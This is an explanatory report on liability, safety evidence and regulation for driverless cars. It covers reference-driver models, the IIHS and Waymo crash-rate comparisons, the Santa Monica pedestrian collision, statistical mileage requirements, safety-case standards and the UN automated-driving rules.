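The objection that a computer cannot be careless matters less than it seems, because negligence law mostly compares conduct with a standard and does not depend on the driver's state of mind. Employers already pay for their employees' negligence without having been careless themselves. The proposal would also simplify cases like the one in Austin. A human driver who passed a loading school bus because someone on the phone had said its signals were off would probably still be negligent.

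### Traffic tickets without a driver

American states are adapting traffic law in a similar way. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn, but they could not issue a ticket because there was no driver to name on it. Since July 2026, California police have been able to give the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which it must pass on to the DMV. The notice carries no automatic fine, but the DMV can use it when deciding whether to restrict a company's permit.

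Texas traffic law treats the owner of the ADS as the vehicle's operator, so Austin's school district could cite Waymo for passing its buses. Arizona also allows citations against the company responsible for a driverless vehicle. An officer needs evidence that the car broke a rule but does not need an explanation of why it did. A ticket does not compensate an injured person, but in many states proof that a driver broke a safety law helps that person establish negligence. It is less clear how far courts will extend this to a company whose software was driving.

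### When a claim needs an explanation

| Rule | What the claimant or police must show | Whether anyone must explain the decision |
|---|---|---|
| German keeper liability | The vehicle's operation caused the harm | No |
| UK insurance for self-driving vehicles | The car was driving itself and caused the accident | No |
| US state traffic citations | The car broke a traffic rule | No, but nobody receives compensation |
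| Koopman and Widen's proposal | A reasonable human driver would have avoided the harm | No |
| EU product liability from 9 December 2026 | A defect and a causal link, or that they are likely if proof is excessively difficult | Sometimes |
| US design-defect claims | A design flaw that was a substantial cause of the harm | Often, unless the flaw lies outside the decision, as in *Benavides* |
| Negligence claims against a developer | Careless development or testing that caused the harm | Often, to prove causation |

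When the law compensates the cyclist without requiring an explanation of the crash, the need for one mostly passes to an insurer, which has more money and expertise and may handle many similar crashes. The insurer can sue the manufacturer, and under the new EU rules it can take over the cyclist's product liability claim, including the presumptions that help her. But if an investigation would cost €500,000 and the cyclist's injuries cost €40,000, the insurer may pay her and raise the fleet's premium instead of investigating. The driving policy would then keep making the same error in similar passes until a regulator or the company looked for the cause.

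## Comparing automated systems with human drivers

Hand-written code, an end-to-end network and a person can all be compared by their driving outcomes, without explaining how any of them makes decisions. This makes the comparison very attractive when a system's policy is opaque. An insurer may not know what caused a driverless fleet's crashes, but it knows how many there were and how far the cars drove. Regulators can judge the fleet on the same evidence.

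Researchers either test a mathematical model of a human driver in the same situation as the automated car and see which does better, or compare a fleet's crashes per mile with the human rate. Both results depend heavily on which human drivers researchers choose for the comparison.

### Average, attentive and careful drivers

The average driver in crash statistics represents all drivers, including those who are drunk, half asleep or looking at a phone. An attentive driver is sober and watching the hazard. The "competent and careful" driver of the UN rules presumably also slows down before a hazard appears.

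An automated car can be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than an attentive one. As a hypothetical example, suppose distracted or impaired people drive 10% of the miles and have 60 of every 100 crashes. Attentive drivers have the other 40 crashes over 90% of the miles, so they would have about 44 if they drove all the miles. An automated fleet that had 50 crashes over the same distance would halve the average crash rate but still crash more often than attentive drivers.

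The UN rules of June 2026 require an automated driving system to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News. Britain's 2024 Act uses a "careful and competent" standard and also aims to make the roads safer overall, so average safety matters too.

Neither phrase has a numerical definition. Draft guidance on the UN rules from July 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, calls the standard a general concept that applies to any technology. Under the draft, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the standard, and allow for national differences. They may use a reference driver (a mathematical model of a human driver), a behaviour-based approach or a combination, and the draft does not presume that any of these is better. The guidance was due before a UN working party in September, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global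 Technical Regulation* (2026).

This flexibility is sensible because no existing model covers every driving situation. But it also lets a manufacturer choose the human driver model that makes its car look best. An approval authority could guard against this by asking for a comparison with a second model.

### A cut-in, step by step

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) contains the clearest published reference driver. The regulation covers automated lane keeping on motorway-like roads, and its original text limited the system to 60 km/h. A typical danger for the system is a cut-in, in which a car from the next lane moves into the gap ahead.

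Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the car cutting in at 40 km/h, so the gap closes at 5.56 metres per second. The reference driver goes through these steps:

| Step | Time it takes | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|
| The other car's centre strays more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane | The clock starts | 0 m |
| The driver perceives the risk | 0.4 s | 2.2 m |
| The driver begins to brake | 0.75 s | 4.2 m |
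| Braking builds up to 0.774 *g* (7.6 m/s²) | 0.6 s | 2.9 m |
| Full braking continues until the speeds match | 0.43 s | 0.7 m |

The total is 10 metres. The regulation treats a cut-in as dangerous only if the time to collision is under two seconds, and here it is 1.8 seconds (10 ÷ 5.56), so the driver responds. If the gap is only eight metres when timing starts, the reference driver hits the other car while going about 18 km/h faster than it. That collision counts as unpreventable, and an automated car that also fails to avoid it has not fallen below the standard.

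The regulation's main text contains a simpler test for cut-ins by a slower car at a steady speed. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision, measured when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane line, exceeds

*v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where *v* is the closing speed in metres per second. In this example the limit is 0.81 seconds, or 4.5 metres. If the other car is 1.8 metres wide, moves sideways at one metre per second and starts in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, that corresponds to a gap of about nine metres when the reference driver's clock starts. A cut-in at 9.5 metres is therefore unpreventable for the reference driver but one that the system must avoid under the main text. The two tests disagree about the same manoeuvre, even though they belong to one regulation.

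The fixed delays come mostly from Japanese research. They make the calculation easy to repeat, although real response times vary with the situation.

### Anticipation and steering

*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares both of these UN models with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, an industry proposal, and the centre's own Fuzzy Safety Model. The UN and industry models assume that a driver either does nothing or brakes fully. The fuzzy model allows degrees of risk, so its driver can slow down gently before there is an emergency.

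Anticipation greatly reduced the number of collisions that the researchers classed as unpreventable. In the eight-metre cut-in, if the driver had braked gently, at 2 metres per second squared, for one second before timing began, the gap would have been nine metres instead of eight and the closing speed 3.6 metres per second instead of 5.6. The reference driver would then need only about six metres to avoid a collision. The fuzzy model also classified real traffic data best of the four, and a proposal to amend the regulation included it. Its developers ran the comparison, so the result calls for some caution, but the benefit of slowing down early follows from simple physics.

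Waymo uses a reference driver called NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"). According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, NIEON brakes much like the UN's Japanese model but can also steer out of danger. In 2022 Waymo researchers simulated NIEON and Waymo's system in reconstructed fatal crashes. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the collisions, and Waymo's system avoided 75%.

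NIEON's response time is not fixed. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes it as a straight line:

response time = *a* + *b* × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time is roughly how long the conflict takes to become obvious, and Waymo fits the line to data from people who were watching the road. Lowering *a* makes the model driver react faster, much like choosing a quicker percentile of the population. Waymo therefore decides how good a human driver its car has to beat, though it says it bases the choice on a minimum level of acceptable risk. The tests also cover only conflicts that someone else starts, so a car that often caused conflicts itself could pass them if it reacted very well.

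### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned onto 24th Street. It was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone.

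Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo braked but struck her near its front-right headlight. She had minor injuries.

Waymo told Fox News that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

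This comparison depends heavily on the human's response time. By a rough calculation, if the human and the car both brake as hard as the reference driver in Regulation No. 157, a human who starts braking only about 0.3 seconds later than the car hits her at 14 mph instead of 6. A human who responded 0.2 seconds sooner than Waymo's modelled driver would have hit her at about 9 mph. Waymo's statement does not give the response time it used for its attentive human driver.

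A stronger objection is that a careful driver would already have been going more slowly. The model starts the human at 17 mph because the Waymo was doing 17 mph. Suppose that the human took one second to start braking and the car 0.7 seconds, and that the girl appeared at the same distance whatever the speed:

| Speed when she appeared | Attentive human | Automated car |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits her at 14 mph | Hits her at 6 mph |
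| 15 mph | Hits her at 7 mph | Stops about 1 m short |
| 10 mph | Stops about 4 m short | Stops about 5 m short |

On these assumptions, the car would have stopped in time if it had kept to the school-zone limit for a few more seconds. A slower approach would also have given the girl more time to cross. She came from the car's left and its right side hit her, so she was already most of the way across its path.

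Waymo can fairly reply that 17 mph was well below the limit and that many human drivers may pass the school faster. Recording speeds on 24th Street at drop-off time would show whether they do, but a regulator would still have to decide what a careful driver should do there.

NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car drove with appropriate caution. The agency noted that other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles were nearby, all of which could have warned a careful driver before the girl appeared. Waymo's figure is good evidence that the car reacted quickly, but it does not bear on whether 17 mph was too fast.

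### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Crash rates include the effects of anticipation, because a car that slows down early has fewer collisions. The best independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). It compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

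The main difficulty in comparing crash rates was that companies had to report almost any contact, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the companies' account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 crashes involving any company's Level 4 vehicles, 159 met or might have met that test. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 of these, over about 50 million miles.

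Waymo's 64 crashes amount to 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers on the same kinds of road, or 68% fewer. The ratio of the two rates is 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40. The width of the interval depends almost entirely on Waymo's crash count, because the human rate is based on about 900,000 crashes. A common approximation for a count of *k* crashes finds the interval's limits by dividing and multiplying the estimate by e^(1.96/√*k*). With *k* = 64 this factor is 1.28, which reproduces the published interval.

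Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was slightly higher in Austin, where there were just two crashes. For cyclists the ratio was 1.19, but its interval of 0.38 to 3.69 is consistent with either a large benefit or a serious problem. David Harkey, who runs IIHS, concluded in its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers".

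Waymo's own comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The second figure implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re have also compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of the latest cars with modern safety features.

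| Source | Miles | Outcome | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crashes a person would report | 68% | 60–75% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Non-fatal injury crashes | 81% | 68–89% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Any reported injury | 82% | About 79–85% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% | About 85–99% |

The intervals in the last two rows are rough calculations from the implied crash counts. They reflect only random variation, not any error in the human benchmark.

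That error could be considerable. In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS put the human rate at 1.27. Waymo's figure is higher partly because it includes an estimate of injury crashes that people never reported, which multiplies the rate by about 1.5. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography. Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most, while the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's weighting is better in principle, because downtown streets are more dangerous. But Waymo's own San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below its benchmark and 47% below the IIHS figure, so the evidence that its rate is lower than the human rate is much stronger than the evidence for how much lower.

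### What outside researchers have questioned

Crashes involving automated cars injure fewer people partly because many of the cars are empty. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside. Having fewer people in danger is a real benefit, but it is not evidence that the cars make better decisions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates the effect of empty cars for driverless cars from all companies. Somebody was injured in 28% of their more serious crashes, compared with 66% for human drivers. Among occupied driverless cars the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap.

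Jang compared the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. This comparison doesn't require mileage data, which only Waymo publishes in sufficient quantity. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path each made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In rear-end crashes that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle struck them. For human drivers as a whole, the ratio is one to one.

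This pattern suggests that the cars rarely fail to stop for traffic ahead, but it could also arise if they brake abruptly and surprise the drivers behind. Jang found no sign of abrupt braking in how the cars were moving at impact. Teoh and colleagues provide some further evidence against it. They found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they did human-driven cars, though the uncertainty interval just includes no difference.

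The companies also write the crash accounts that researchers rely on. Jang used a language model to classify these accounts and compared the results with the recorded points of contact. According to those records, the automated car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang attributes the discrepancy to the operators' wording, and used the contact records rather than the model's classifications for the rear-end result.

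The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed fault in 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025. The crash most clearly Waymo's fault was a mechanical failure in which a wheel came off. Low fault is encouraging, but a review of fault can miss crashes that a more careful driver would have prevented.

### How many miles show that deaths are rare

The most serious crashes are the hardest to compare because they are rare. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the IIHS study. Human drivers in the same areas would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time.

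The number of miles needed follows from a short argument. If deaths occur independently at a rate of *F* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is e^(−*Fn*). To claim with confidence *C* that the true rate is below *F*, this chance must be no more than 1 − *C*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives:

*n* = −ln(1 − *C*)/*F*

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, popularised this calculation in 2016. They used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or 0.0000000109 per mile. At 95% confidence, dividing −ln(0.05), which is about 3.0, by the rate per mile gives 275 million miles without a death.

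Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far, but there has been a death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist died after running into the back of a Waymo, falling and being hit by another car, whose driver fled, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Data*. Excluding this death because the Waymo did not cause it would be unfair unless the human rate also excluded similar deaths. With one death included, Waymo must drive about 435 million miles before the chance of seeing at most one death at the human rate falls to 5%. Each further death raises the required mileage.

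The choice of *F* matters as much as the count. The national rate includes freeways, which are safer per mile than city streets. On the streets in the IIHS study, human-driven vehicles were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. With that benchmark, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. The two rates measure slightly different things, because a two-car crash that kills one person counts as one death but two involvements.

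Showing that a fleet's death rate is no worse than the human rate takes less driving than estimating it precisely. To estimate the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 96 deaths, since 1.96/√96 is 0.2. At the US death rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to have that many.

Most studies use injuries and airbag deployments because these are more common than deaths and so produce results much sooner. This works if minor and fatal crashes have similar causes, but a driving policy could avoid nearly all minor collisions and still have a rare, deadly fault. Deaths may also not be independent, because one storm could lead many cars running the same software into the same error. A formula that assumes independence would then overstate the strength of the evidence.

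### What changes while the miles add up

In the first half of 2026, Waymo's cars drove about 15 million miles a month in its four longest-established cities. At that pace, driving 275 million miles would take 18 months, and the software will have changed many times by then. One month of driving without a death on a single release rules out, at 95% confidence, only death rates above about 20 per 100 million miles, or 18 times the US average.

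Miles driven on earlier releases are still useful evidence, since most of the system carries over from one release to the next. But nobody could have learned from them that the August 2025 release would make cars pass stopped school buses. The hardware changes too. The car in Santa Monica ran Waymo's fifth-generation system, and in July 2026 Waymo began testing its sixth generation on a new model of car. Publishing crashes and miles separately for each major release would let outsiders check whether a new version was worse, at least for common kinds of crash.

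Crash rates also depend on where the cars drive. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. The IIHS study left out freeways, and Waymo's cities have little snow. Roads with limits of 25 mph or less accounted for 48% of Waymo's crashes in the study but only 8% of human drivers' crashes, which suggests that Waymo's cars spent much more of their time on slow streets. When Waymo suspends service because of flooding, its cars also avoid some of the most dangerous hours, while crashes by human drivers who stay on the road count toward the benchmark. Staying off flooded roads is good judgement, but a person at the company, rather than the driving system, may have made that decision.

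Waymo's crash rate measures its whole service, including its remote workers, and federal crash reports do not distinguish remote driving from advice. The rate could change if Waymo hired fewer remote workers or asked them different questions, even if the driving policy stayed the same. Engineers could estimate the workers' contribution by replaying past requests for help in simulation without the workers' answers, but none of the companies has published such a test.

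Crash rates leave out bad decisions that don't cause a crash. When the Waymo in Austin passed a loading school bus after a worker gave it a wrong answer, it hit nobody, so the mistake did not add to its crash rate.

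## Safety cases and approval for systems that cannot be fully inspected

A regulator can't wait for a crash record before deciding whether a new driverless car may go on the road. The company instead presents a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a learned policy, the company has to argue from a limited number of tests that the system will also be acceptably safe on untested streets, and it has no readable code to support that argument.

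### How engineers check ordinary car software

Carmakers usually trace each requirement to a part of the design, then to lines of code, then to tests of that code. Engineers call this the V-model because the work runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts. If the brake lights must come on when the driver presses the brake pedal, a reviewer can find the code that turns them on, see that nothing else overrides it and check that a test covers it.

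An end-to-end driving system contains no explicit instruction to yield to pedestrians. A reviewer who finds 40,000 training clips of cars waiting at crossings still doesn't know what the network learned from them. The requirement is also vague, because it is hard to define when someone on the kerb is about to cross.

Tests were never meant to be the whole argument that a system is safe. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, discuss Koopman's remark that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee". Careful engineering gives people good reason to believe a system is safe before they test it, and the tests then confirm or refute that belief.

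How confident engineers should be in a release after testing depends on how confident they were before. Suppose an acceptable release never fails a certain test and a bad one fails on average once in 1,000 runs. The bad release has about a 37% chance of passing 1,000 runs in a row. If careful design had already made the engineers 95% confident in the release, passing all 1,000 runs raises their confidence to 98%. If they started at 50%, the same result raises it only to 73%.

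### What the standards add

Four engineering standards cover different parts of the problem.

| Standard | What it covers | Example with a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | A camera fails and the software keeps using its last image |
| ISO 21448 | Danger from a system that has no fault but isn't good enough | Low sun hides a pedestrian from a working camera |
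| ISO/PAS 8800 | Weaknesses in trained models and their data | The training recordings include too few wheelchair users |
| UL 4600 | The safety case as a whole | The company's argument leaves out people who cross away from crossings |

ISO 26262 is the oldest of these standards and fits learned policies worst. It addresses hazards caused by faults, but a network can drive at a wheelchair user even when every component is working as its makers intended. Under ISO 21448, engineers therefore search for conditions that make a fault-free system dangerous. UL 4600, an American standard, lists topics that a safety case must cover and requires an independent assessment, but it does not set a required level of driving performance.

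ISO/PAS 8800 adds processes for managing data, training models and monitoring them in use. Nolte and colleagues point out that the standard relies on engineers having already analysed the safety of the whole car, but gives no specific method for turning a requirement such as "do not hit pedestrians" into a target for a network. For example, if a detector finds 99% of pedestrians, the car's safety still depends on whether the 1% it misses are distant figures on the pavement or people stepping off the kerb.

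### Open roads and opaque software

Nolte and colleagues, who include engineers from Mercedes-Benz and the lorry maker MAN, argue that many of the difficulties people attribute to AI come from driving on open roads. In their example, an automated car approaches a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. If its engineers never specified that hidden areas can contain people, the car may be going too fast to stop.

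That danger is the same whether a network or hand-written code plans the path. In both cases, engineers start to address it by adding hidden areas to their description of the street and requiring the car to allow for people in them. The only difference is that engineers who use trained models then also have to put such scenes in the training data, perhaps with the hidden areas labelled.

Nolte and colleagues are right to look first for missing requirements. A company that blames its network for a situation nobody thought of will retrain the network and may miss the next omission. But once the requirement exists, it is harder to check in a learned policy than in hand-written code. A reviewer can read the speed limit a programmer wrote for passing parked cars. With a learned policy, engineers have to find out whether it learned to slow down for hidden areas or only for the kinds of van in the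 training clips. Nolte and colleagues accept that networks have their own problems, including large changes in output after slight changes in input.

In 2023, the safety researchers Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd proposed a way to separate these sources of doubt. For any automated car, uncertainty comes from the complexity of the world, the limits of its sensors and the complexity of the system itself. A trained model raises narrower questions, such as whether engineers fully described its possible inputs, whether the data represent those inputs and whether the model performs well enough on them. Confidence in the safety case depends on the answers. Some uncertainty always remains, because nobody can list everything that might happen on a street.

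### A small safety case

A company that wants to show that its driverless car yields to pedestrians needs a claim that evidence could refute. For instance, it could claim that on dry city streets in daylight, this software release fails to yield in fewer than one in 100,000 encounters where a pedestrian has priority. It would then argue that the training data represent the pedestrians on those streets, that the policy yields to them in simulation, and that track and road tests show the simulation is realistic.

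The results in the table are invented. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, as in the calculation for deaths per mile.

| Evidence | Result | What it supports | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 40,000 recorded encounters, checked for age, clothing and mobility aids | The policy had examples of the people it will meet | Nobody may have thought to check for some groups |
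| Simulation | No failures in 300,000 encounters | A simulated failure rate below 1 in 100,000 | Real people may behave differently |
| Track | No failures in 60 runs with moving dummies | The real sensors and brakes work in these scenes | The failure rate could be nearly 5% |
| Road | No failures in 30,000 encounters | The policy copes with real pedestrians | The failure rate could be nearly 1 in 10,000 |

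Only the simulation is large enough to support the claim, as the road tests alone could not rule out a failure rate almost ten times too high. The case therefore depends on the simulator. The track and road tests are most useful for checking it, for example by recreating each track run in simulation and comparing where the car starts to brake.

When engineers can't fully inspect a driving system, they have less reason to assume that it will handle untested encounters as it handled the tested ones. With a hand-written planner, they might be able to show that the colour of a pedestrian's coat doesn't affect the decision to yield, so they wouldn't need to test different coats. With an end-to-end network, any visible detail could affect the decision. Ten yes-or-no details, such as whether the pedestrian has an umbrella or a van is nearby, make 1,024 combinations, and thirty make more than a billion.

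Causal confusion can also make test results misleading. If nearly all the recorded pedestrians crossed at painted markings, the policy may have learned to yield to the markings instead of the pedestrians. Tests based on the same recordings would not expose this, however many the company ran.

Counterfactual replay can fix part of the argument. Engineers could erase the markings from thousands of scenes and test whether the car still yields. If it does, it is unlikely to depend on the markings, though it might depend on a cue that nobody thought to erase. A reasoning trace that mentions the pedestrian is much weaker evidence, because the text may have had little effect on the car's path.

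The company should also decide in advance what would make it withdraw the claim. At the claimed rate of one failure to yield per 100,000 encounters, a fleet would fail about twice in 200,000. The chance of eight or more failures at that rate is only about 0.1%, so if the fleet failed eight times, the company could no longer defend its case.

### Readable rules around a learned policy

Engineers can also limit what a policy does without explaining its decisions. A separate checker, written in ordinary code, compares each proposed path with a set of rules and replaces any path that breaks them with a safer one. Waymo's onboard checking layer appears to have a similar purpose.

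The best-known rules of this kind are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which engineers at the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017. The minimum distance for following another car is:

*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)²/2*b*ᵣ − *v*_f²/2*b*_f

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes a bad case, in which the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate *b*_f while the rear car accelerates at *a* throughout its response time and then brakes at only *b*ᵣ.

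Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 3 metres per second squared, and the braking rates are 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front one:

| Step | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The rear car responds, speeding up to 16.5 m/s | 15 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² | 7.9 m |
| The rear car brakes to a stop | 16.5² ÷ (2 × 4) | 34.0 m |
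| The front car brakes to a stop | 15² ÷ (2 × 8) | 14.1 m |
| Minimum gap | 7.9 + 34.0 − 14.1 | 27.8 m |

If the gap between the two cars falls below 27.8 metres, the checker makes the rear car brake, whatever the network proposed. A reviewer can confirm the arithmetic without knowing anything about the network. As long as both cars stay within the assumed limits, the rear car will not hit the front one.

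People choose those limits, and the minimum gap is sensitive to them. If the company assumes that its own car will also brake at 8 metres per second squared, the gap falls to 10.8 metres. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 39.2 metres. Cautious assumptions also have a drawback, because other drivers may keep moving into a gap of nearly two seconds.

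Correct rules still fail when the car's perception is wrong. Suppose the car ahead is 28 metres away and travelling at 12 metres per second, but the software estimates its speed as 15. The minimum gap is really 32.9 metres, but the checker calculates 27.8 and lets the car carry on. If the software doesn't detect the car ahead at all, it never applies the rule. A rule about yielding to people crossing the road could have done little in the 2018 Tempe crash, because Uber's software kept discarding its record of where Elaine Herzberg had been.

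A checker with its own sensors and detection software gives more protection than one that relies on the policy's perception. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. But darkness or glare can affect both detectors, so the real rate will be higher. The checker's rules also cover only what people have managed to write down, so the policy still has to predict whether a person on the kerb is about to cross.

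### What the UN rules require

The UN adopted two sets of rules because countries approve vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The regulation will fail if more than one-fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within the six-month period, according to the United Nations notice. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each participating country is expected to start bringing some or all of a GTR into its own law, and to notify the UN forum if it cannot.

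Both rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-fail tests, as Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under Regulation No. 185, the company in the pedestrian example would go through roughly four stages.

For the management audit, the company needs a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and reducing risks throughout the life of the automated driving system. GlobalAutoRegs describes proposed guidance under which the authority checks that the company's safety policy sets out its principles, safety governance and evidence of its commitment. An auditor might ask who can stop a software release that makes the vehicle yield less reliably to wheelchair users.

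The company tests the automated driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. According to UN News, it must also show that its test environments are credible. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, complained that the simulation requirements in the draft global technical regulation covered even the qualifications of individual staff. That requirement seems less excessive when a safety case depends on simulation as heavily as the one above.

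In a safety case, the company presents claims, arguments and evidence that the automated driving system is free from unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. The draft global technical regulation also required an independent review but, according to the Alliance, did not specify the reviewer's qualifications or whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company. The authority assesses the case and can run its own confirmatory tests.

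The company reports serious occurrences once the cars are on the road. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs would treat certain performance limitations as unreasonable risks even when the automated driving system is operating within its declared operational design domain, so a pattern of failing to yield might be reportable before anyone is hurt.

Monitoring is most useful if it gives warning before a crash. The European Commission tested possible warning signs on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. The dataset records human drivers, so the same measures may work less well for automated cars, which can make different mistakes.

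### What they leave to companies

The rules are meant to be technology-neutral, so a learned policy has to meet the same general requirements as hand-written code. The draft GTR required that an ADS's driving "shall not cause collisions" and that the ADS obey traffic rules. The Alliance calls the collision requirement unachievable and would prefer a requirement to avoid unreasonable risk.

In 2024 the UN forum adopted a separate document with more specific advice on AI. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) records its recommendation that AI-related software updates should not significantly change certified functions unless certification resumes. The recommendation is difficult to apply to a learned policy, because retraining to improve one manoeuvre can unintentionally change others.

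Companies have considerable freedom in how they make their safety case. They choose how to apply the standard of a competent and careful driver, and the Alliance complains that the draft gave no guidance on how many test scenarios are enough. Without a benchmark, a company can't know when it has tested enough, and an authority can't easily know either, especially when any visible detail might affect the driving policy.

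Britain has found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them, and that some assessments have no matching requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The accompanying guidance document may help authorities apply the rules consistently, but it cannot create new obligations. The document went to the UN forum in November 2026, and a vote was expected in March (GlobalAutoRegs).

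China's own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, takes effect for new vehicle types in July 2027 and for all types a year later (GlobalAutoRegs). China's representative told a UN working party in January that the national rules were based on the draft GTR but had additional, more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs).

### Proposals for end-to-end systems and AI

In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN working group consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal, Japan says these systems respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps. It also raises concerns about how little people can see of the systems' decisions, whether tests are reproducible and how investigators would find the cause of a crash. Japan suggests identifying the main issues and discussing possible requirements before amending the rules.

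This plan is cautious, since it commits nobody to any particular requirement. Some useful requirements would not involve reading the network's weights. For example, regulators could require a company to keep every release in a form that investigators can run, and to record enough sensor data to replay a collision many times. Both would address Japan's concerns about reproducibility and crash investigation.

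Later that month, the Netherlands proposed instead that companies have an organisation-level AI management system covering data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. The proposal is meant to avoid the need for product-specific AI test procedures and for new approval of updated models.

The Dutch approach would suit a fleet that receives new software every few weeks, because an authority could hardly repeat a full approval each time. But a company can follow a sound procedure and still release a bad model. Waymo's August 2025 release changed how its software predicted other road users, and its cars then began passing stopped school buses. As a compromise, an authority could let small updates go out under the management system but require new evidence when a release behaves differently in a fixed set of test scenes, including some with school buses.

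In the United States, NHTSA is considering chapters on safety cases, safety management and testing methods for its new voluntary guidance. The chapters could give companies a common idea of what a good safety case contains, but companies would be free to ignore them. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the next phase of work on the UN rules should include at least two rounds of amendments.

### When a company argues its own case

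A company that writes its own safety case has a strong interest in concluding that its system is safe. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson warned in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She would rather they try to show that it is unsafe.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had already prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway. He also criticised QinetiQ for failing to do its job properly as independent adviser.

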